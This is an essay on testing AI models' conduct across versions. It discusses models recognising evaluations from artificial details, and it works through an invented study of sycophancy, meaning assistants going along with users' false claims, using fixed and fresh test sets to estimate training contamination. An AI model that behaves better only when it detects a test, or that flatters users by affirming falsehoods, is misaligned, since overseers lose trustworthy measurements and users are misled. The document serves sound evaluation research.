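New situations protect against training on the test, but a model can recognise a test it has never seen from its artificial details. How often this happens depends heavily on the test and the settings. In Apollo's simulated environments, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum, compared with 8.83 percent in OpenAI's replay. Apollo and OpenAI may have counted mentions differently, but the gap between Apollo's two settings suggests that raising the reasoning effort between rounds may also raise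 recognition.

A new set of situations can introduce a false trend if it is more or less realistic than the previous one. If the autumn situations are more convincing, the assistant will recognise fewer of them as tests and may seem to have become worse. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading was more common in its latest replay than in an earlier one, and attributes this to a change in the mix of conversations. Running the old version of the assistant on the new situations corrects for changes in realism that affect both versions equally, but not for a newer version's greater skill at spotting tests.

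Situations taken from real use are harder to recognise as tests, though the evidence is mixed. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared real coding sessions with three kinds of audit: scenarios derived from real sessions, invented scenarios in a real coding environment, and scenarios in which the auditor invented everything. It measured recognition by looking for signs of it in the model's internal activity and by asking the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic test.

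Both measures were best at separating fully invented scenarios from real sessions. The internal measure could not distinguish scenarios derived from real sessions from the sessions themselves, but the model's own ratings could to some extent. Only the internal measure could distinguish invented scenarios in a real coding environment from real sessions. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to the real transcripts used for comparison, some of which other models had written. The other models' transcripts scored higher on the internal measure than Sonnet 5's own sessions and lower on the ratings. Anthropic concludes that using real transcripts improves realism, but notes that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcript to start from.

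Real traffic suits common tasks better than rare and dangerous ones, for which testers still have to invent scenarios. Outsiders who can't see real traffic or a model's full reasoning can still ask each version, after it finishes a task, how likely it thinks the situation was to be a test. If the newer version is much better at telling tests from real use, the tester should treat an improvement in its conduct with more caution.

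## A worked design with a fixed set and a fresh set

When a developer replaces one version of an assistant with another, a tester can run both on a fixed set of situations and a fresh set. The later version may have been trained on the fixed set but cannot have been trained on the fresh set, so a much larger improvement on the fixed set points to contamination. The invented study below applies this design to sycophancy in version A of an assistant and its successor, version B.

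### The behaviour and the scoring rule

The word "sycophancy" covers several kinds of conduct that need different tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between an assistant giving up a correct answer when a user objects, siding with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image, for example by accepting a premise it should challenge. The study described here measures how often an assistant goes along with a false claim that it would reject when asked about it neutrally.

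In each situation, a user states a false belief and asks for help with something that depends on it, such as a school talk about the unused 90 percent of the brain. The reply counts as agreement if it affirms the belief or builds on it without correcting it. A reply that avoids the point does not count as agreement, but the tester reports the share of these replies separately.

An assistant may also repeat a false claim out of ignorance. The tester therefore puts each claim to both versions as a neutral question, in a separate conversation, and keeps only the claims that both reject. If each version had its own list of claims, the two rates would be measured on different situations. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) had this problem with five models and recalculated its rates on the 126 items that all five had answered correctly. Every model was less sycophantic on these items, because models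 handle them well.

The wording of the user's message matters too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark on which models had been more sycophantic when users objected before the model answered than when they objected afterwards. In the two mildest forms of the objection, only the early version named an answer, and naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 points. When both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the question raised the rate of giving in by 19 points for one small model and lowered it by 8 for another.

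Both the old and new sets in the study follow the same template and have the same mix of users, because differences in such details could cause a gap in scores that has nothing to do with contamination. Half the users are simply mistaken, a quarter claim expertise and a quarter are distressed. Each set also has 100 true claims, scored separately, because a version of the assistant that contradicted everyone would otherwise look like an improvement.

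### Four runs in the same weeks

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Training of version A ends |
| March | The tester writes the fixed set, F: 400 false claims |
| April | The tester runs A on F and keeps F unpublished |
| August | Training of version B ends |
| September | The tester writes the fresh set, N: 400 new false claims from the same specification |
| October | The tester runs A and B on both F and N |

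On this timetable, A cannot have trained on either set, and B could have trained on F but not on the other set. The tester never published F, but the provider received it during the April run. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) warns that keeping test data private does not guarantee that it stays out of training.

The tester uses dated snapshots of both versions, runs the four combinations in random order, and keeps a run record for each. Running A on F again in October also gives a null test. If the same snapshot scores very differently in April and October, the interface, the harness or the judge has probably changed.

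### The contamination estimate

Suppose the October runs give these rates:

| Agrees with false claims | Version A | Version B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, F | 30% | 12% | −18 |
| Fresh set, N | 34% | 25% | −9 |

The tester reports both changes. Their average, −13.5 points, would describe neither the old situations nor the new ones, and it would shift if the tester merely made one set larger. The fall of 9 points on N is the better estimate of how the assistant's conduct has changed. The contamination estimate is the difference between the changes:

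[B(F) − A(F)] − [B(N) − A(N)] = (12 − 30) − (25 − 34) = −18 − (−9) = −9

The minus sign means contamination lowered B's agreement on F, so the fixed set overstates the improvement by 9 points.

B agrees with 12 percent of the old claims and 25 percent of the new ones, but this 13-point gap would be misleading without version A. A, which trained on neither set, also agrees less often with the old claims, by 4 points, so that part of B's gap probably reflects harder new claims. Such differences in difficulty can be large. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a reanalysis in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on one benchmark's original questions than on paraphrases of them.

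The margin of error depends on all four rates. If every reply is independent of the others, the variances add up, and the standard error is

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.34 × 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 400] = √(0.7275 / 400) ≈ 0.0426

or about 4.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.4 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from −17.4 to −0.6.

Both versions answer the same claims, however, so their replies are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the tester subtracts twice the covariance for each set:

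F: 2 × 0.5 × √(0.2100 × 0.1056) ≈ 0.149

N: 2 × 0.5 × √(0.2244 × 0.1875) ≈ 0.205

√[(0.7275 − 0.149 − 0.205) / 400] ≈ 0.0306

The margin shrinks to 6.0 points, and the interval becomes −15.0 to −3.0. A correlation of 0.5 is optimistic for F, because it would mean that about 44 of B's 48 agreements were on claims A had also agreed with, which is close to the most these two rates allow. In a real study, the tester would calculate the covariance from the paired replies instead of assuming it.

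Even 400 situations per set are barely enough. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) takes 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect a study would detect four times out of five. With 400 situations per set, that is 11.9 points if replies are independent and 8.6 if they are correlated. At these rates, to detect contamination of 5 points equally reliably, the tester would need about 2,280 situations per set with independent replies or 1,170 with correlated ones.

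### How the estimate can mislead

The calculation assumes that A's result on F is uncontaminated. Suppose instead that the tester wrote F before A's training ended, that A's developer trained on it, and that without this training A would have agreed with 36 percent of the old claims, not 30. If B's conduct really improved by 9 points, its uncontaminated rate on F would be 27 percent, so contamination would have lowered its measured rate by 15 points, to 12 percent. The estimate would still be −9, because it captures only the contamination added since A. If training on F had lowered both versions' rates by the same amount, the estimate would be zero.

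The calculation also assumes that a real change in conduct affects both sets equally. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) shows that it may not. Training against sycophancy made five models 15 to 17 points less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user, but only 0 to 4 points less likely to give in when the user asked whether they were sure. If F contained only suggested answers and N only the follow-up question, the estimate would show 11 to 17 points of contamination where there was none. Because the sets in the study have the same mix of users, the tester can calculate the estimate separately for mistaken, expert and distressed users, though the margins for each group are much wider.

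Sets matched by design can still draw different responses, so the tester should check how large a difference would change the result. Opoku and Banahene do this for tests of ability by comparing a model's scores on published questions and on private rewrites. They use a private control bank to estimate how much rewriting alone changes the score, then widen the interval to allow for a possible mismatch between the control bank and the benchmark. In the sycophancy study, an allowance of 3 points would widen the narrower interval enough to reach zero, and an allowance of less than 1 point would do the same for the wider one. In one of Opoku and Banahene's simulations, the true mismatch was 5 points, and intervals calculated without an allowance contained the right answer only 44.5 percent of the time.

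Whether two changes are equal can depend on the scale. Federiakin notes that average scores rank models but do not have equal units, whereas logits have equal units if the statistical model fits. Agreement in the study falls by 1.15 logits on F and 0.44 on N, and the conclusion is the same on either scale. But if agreement on F had fallen from 10 to 6 percent, the fall would have been 5 points smaller than on N but slightly larger in logits. The tester should choose the scale before the run and try to write sets with similar starting rates.

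Contamination may also spread to the fresh set. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 published maths questions each. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points on those questions, relative to questions left out of the training, and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. Comparing the originals with the rewrites would have revealed only 6 of those 25 points. The rewrites kept the same numbers and answers, so the result probably overstates how far training on one false claim would carry over to an unrelated one. But a new set can be too familiar even if it shares no facts with the old one. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes new, unpublished items whose pattern is so common in training data that a model can answer them without the reasoning they are meant to test.

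The table shows how the same two results, −18 on F and −9 on N, divide up if part of the contamination effect carries over.

| Share that carries over to N | Contamination on F | Contamination on N | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| A quarter | −12 | −3 | −6 |
| Half | −18 | −9 | 0 |

If half of the effect carried over, B would be no better than A outside this kind of test, and the four rates cannot rule that out. A small third set can help if it differs sharply from the other two, for instance by placing the false claim midway through a long coding session. An improvement there would be hard to attribute to training on short requests about popular myths.

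If the judge missed more of B's agreements, or B recognised tests better, B's rate would fall on both sets. Much of that drop cancels out in the contamination estimate, but it remains in the change on N, where it looks like better conduct. People therefore need to label a sample of replies from all four combinations. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues had four people label 48 replies, and their model judge agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with one another.

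### Reading the two results together

The table gives the most likely reading of each combination. "No clear change" means the interval includes zero and is narrow enough to rule out a change that would matter.

| | N: agreement falls | N: no clear change | N: agreement rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F: agreement falls** | Conduct has improved. A clearly larger fall on F points to contamination. | The improvement is confined to the old situations, probably through contamination. | Conduct has worsened, and contamination hides this on F. |
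| **F: no clear change** | F may have too few agreements left to show progress, or N may exploit A's particular weaknesses. | Any change is smaller than the margins. | Conduct has worsened, and contamination may have offset this on F. |
| **F: agreement rises** | The sets probably measure different things, or a run has failed. | B may do worse with a kind of user or claim that is more common in F. | Conduct has worsened. |

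A statistically significant change on one set but not the other is not enough to infer contamination. Suppose agreement falls by 8 points on the fixed set and 5 on the fresh set, each with a margin of error of 6. Only the fall on the fixed set is significant, but the two falls differ by 3 points with a margin of error of 8.5, so the difference between them is not significant.

Close agreement between the sets is only partly reassuring. *GIM* (2026), an ability test with a public half and a private half, reports a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on the two halves across 47 model configurations, and no model scored noticeably better on the public half. But contamination that raised a model's scores on both halves equally would produce the same results.

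### Dividing a limited budget

Splitting 800 situations equally between F and N gives a contamination estimate close to the most precise possible. Moving some situations from F to N makes that estimate only slightly less precise and gives a better measure of the change in conduct. The margins below use the rates in the example and a correlation of 0.5.

| Situations in F | Situations in N | Margin for the change on N | Margin for the contamination estimate |
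|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 6.3 points | 7.1 points |
| 400 | 400 | 4.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 200 | 600 | 3.6 points | 6.7 points |

Opoku and Banahene similarly recommend that their audits use at least as many private control questions as published ones. Their rule for claiming contamination required the result to hold after allowing for uncertainty in the controls. With 200 published maths questions and 60 controls, the rule would have detected a ten-point advantage only 5 percent of the time. With 800 published questions and 200 controls, that rose to 58 percent.

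The tester also has to choose between more situations and more replies to each. Suppose that writing and checking a situation costs $4, that generating and judging a reply costs 5 cents, and that half of the variance in the estimate comes from randomness in the replies. Collecting five replies per situation instead of one would reduce the variance by 40 percent for an extra $320. Getting the same reduction by adding situations would take 267 more per set and cost about $2,200. By October it is too late to enlarge F, because new situations would not have been available during B's training. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues collected 20 replies per item, but under these assumptions, going from 5 to 20 would reduce the variance by only another 12.5 percent.

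If money runs short, the tester should track fewer behaviours before dropping any of the four runs, since the contamination estimate depends on all four.

### Rules fixed in advance

Before the October runs, the tester publishes a short plan. In it, the tester names the change on N as the main result and specifies the scale, the smallest change that matters, how to treat evasive replies, when to exclude a conversation and how many behaviours are being tested.

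Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. If 12 uncontaminated models each have a 5 percent chance of appearing contaminated, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 46 percent. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models on its original problems and on reworded ones. One model, o1-mini, did 4.0 points worse on the reworded problems, with a margin of 3.6, but this was no longer significant after a correction for the 12 comparisons. If the sycophancy study were one of three such tests and the tester divided the 5 percent error rate among them, the wider interval would run from −19.2 to 1.2 and no longer exclude zero, while the narrower one would run from −16.3 to −1.7 and still exclude it.

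A plan should also say what happens if something goes wrong. Opoku and Banahene first limited answers to 320 tokens, which cut off up to 41 percent of one model's answers to the maths questions. They announced a second run with a 768-token limit before carrying it out, and published both sets of results. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the published questions rose from 71 to 93 percent, but the gap between its scores on published and rewritten questions barely changed. If they had replaced the first run without saying so, readers could not have known whether they had chosen the more convenient result.

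### Later rounds

Statistical agencies have long replaced part of a sample while keeping the rest. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the monthly unemployment rate, divides its households into eight groups. Each group answers for four months, leaves for eight, and returns for a final four. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* (2018), three quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next, and half is the same as a year earlier. This overlap makes estimates from different months positively correlated, which improves the measurement of change for the same reason that shared questions do. The survey has used this pattern since July 1953. The bureau also uses it to introduce a completely new sample one group at a time, most recently from April 2025 to July 2026, according to its *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*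 (2025).

Someone testing assistants could rotate situations in a similar way. Each round would have 400 new situations and 400 from earlier rounds, and no situation would appear in more than three rounds.

| Round | Versions | Situations kept from earlier rounds | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | A and B | 400 from F | 400 (N) |
| April 2027 | B and C | 200 from F, 200 from N | 400 |
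| October 2027 | C and D | 200 from N, 200 from April 2027 | 400 |

In April 2027, the 200 situations from N are the best fixed set for comparing B with C, because B's training ended before they existed. With the 200 from F, the tester can detect only the contamination added since B. The tester randomly selects which situations to keep, so that B's failures are not overrepresented.

Rotation also lets the tester check for wear. If agreement falls from B to C by 5 points on the new situations, 9 on those from N and 14 on those from F, the improvement is larger on older situations, as it would be if contamination built up. The survey has a comparable problem. In *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017) found that the measured unemployment rate depends on how many months a group has been in the sample, although every group should represent the whole country, and that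 this bias has worsened over time. The interview method may be part of the cause. The Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse* (2022) notes that interviewers typically visit households in their first and fifth months, when more households fail to respond, and mostly telephone in the other months. The tester can avoid this complication by running old and new situations together under the same conditions.

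The tester should retire a situation early if someone publishes or quotes it, if its claim is no longer clearly false, or if the provider says it used the tester's traffic for training. If improvement on a situation is suspiciously large, the tester should investigate the situation but not remove it for that reason. If the tester dropped every claim on which B improved sharply, the fixed set would no longer show the contamination or much of the real progress.

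The provider may withdraw B before C's training has ended. If the tester runs B on the next round's situations before the withdrawal, the provider receives them in time to train C on them. The tester can work around this by writing 800 situations, running B on a random 400, and storing the other 400 where no provider can see them. Later, C answers all 800. Because the split is random, the tester can compare B's rate on the first half with C's rate on the second. The difference between C's rates on the two halves estimates contamination. Comparing B and C on different situations loses the benefit of pairing, so with rates of 34 and 25 percent the margin for the change in conduct would be 6.3 points instead of 4.5.

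### When to publish the situations

Before each round, the tester can publish a hash of every set so that readers can check later that the situations stayed the same. With the results, the tester publishes the template, the scoring rule, the rates for each kind of user and perhaps ten example situations, which are not used again. The tester should delay publishing a list of the claims on which the assistant failed, since the developer could use it to decide what to train on.

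The tester can publish retired situations in full, with all the replies and scores. Opoku and Banahene released their questions after scoring and advise everyone to treat them as used from then on. In the rotation above, the tester would publish the claims in F after April 2027, about a year after their first use. Until then, the tester can ask an outside reader, working offline, to check a sample for mistakes.
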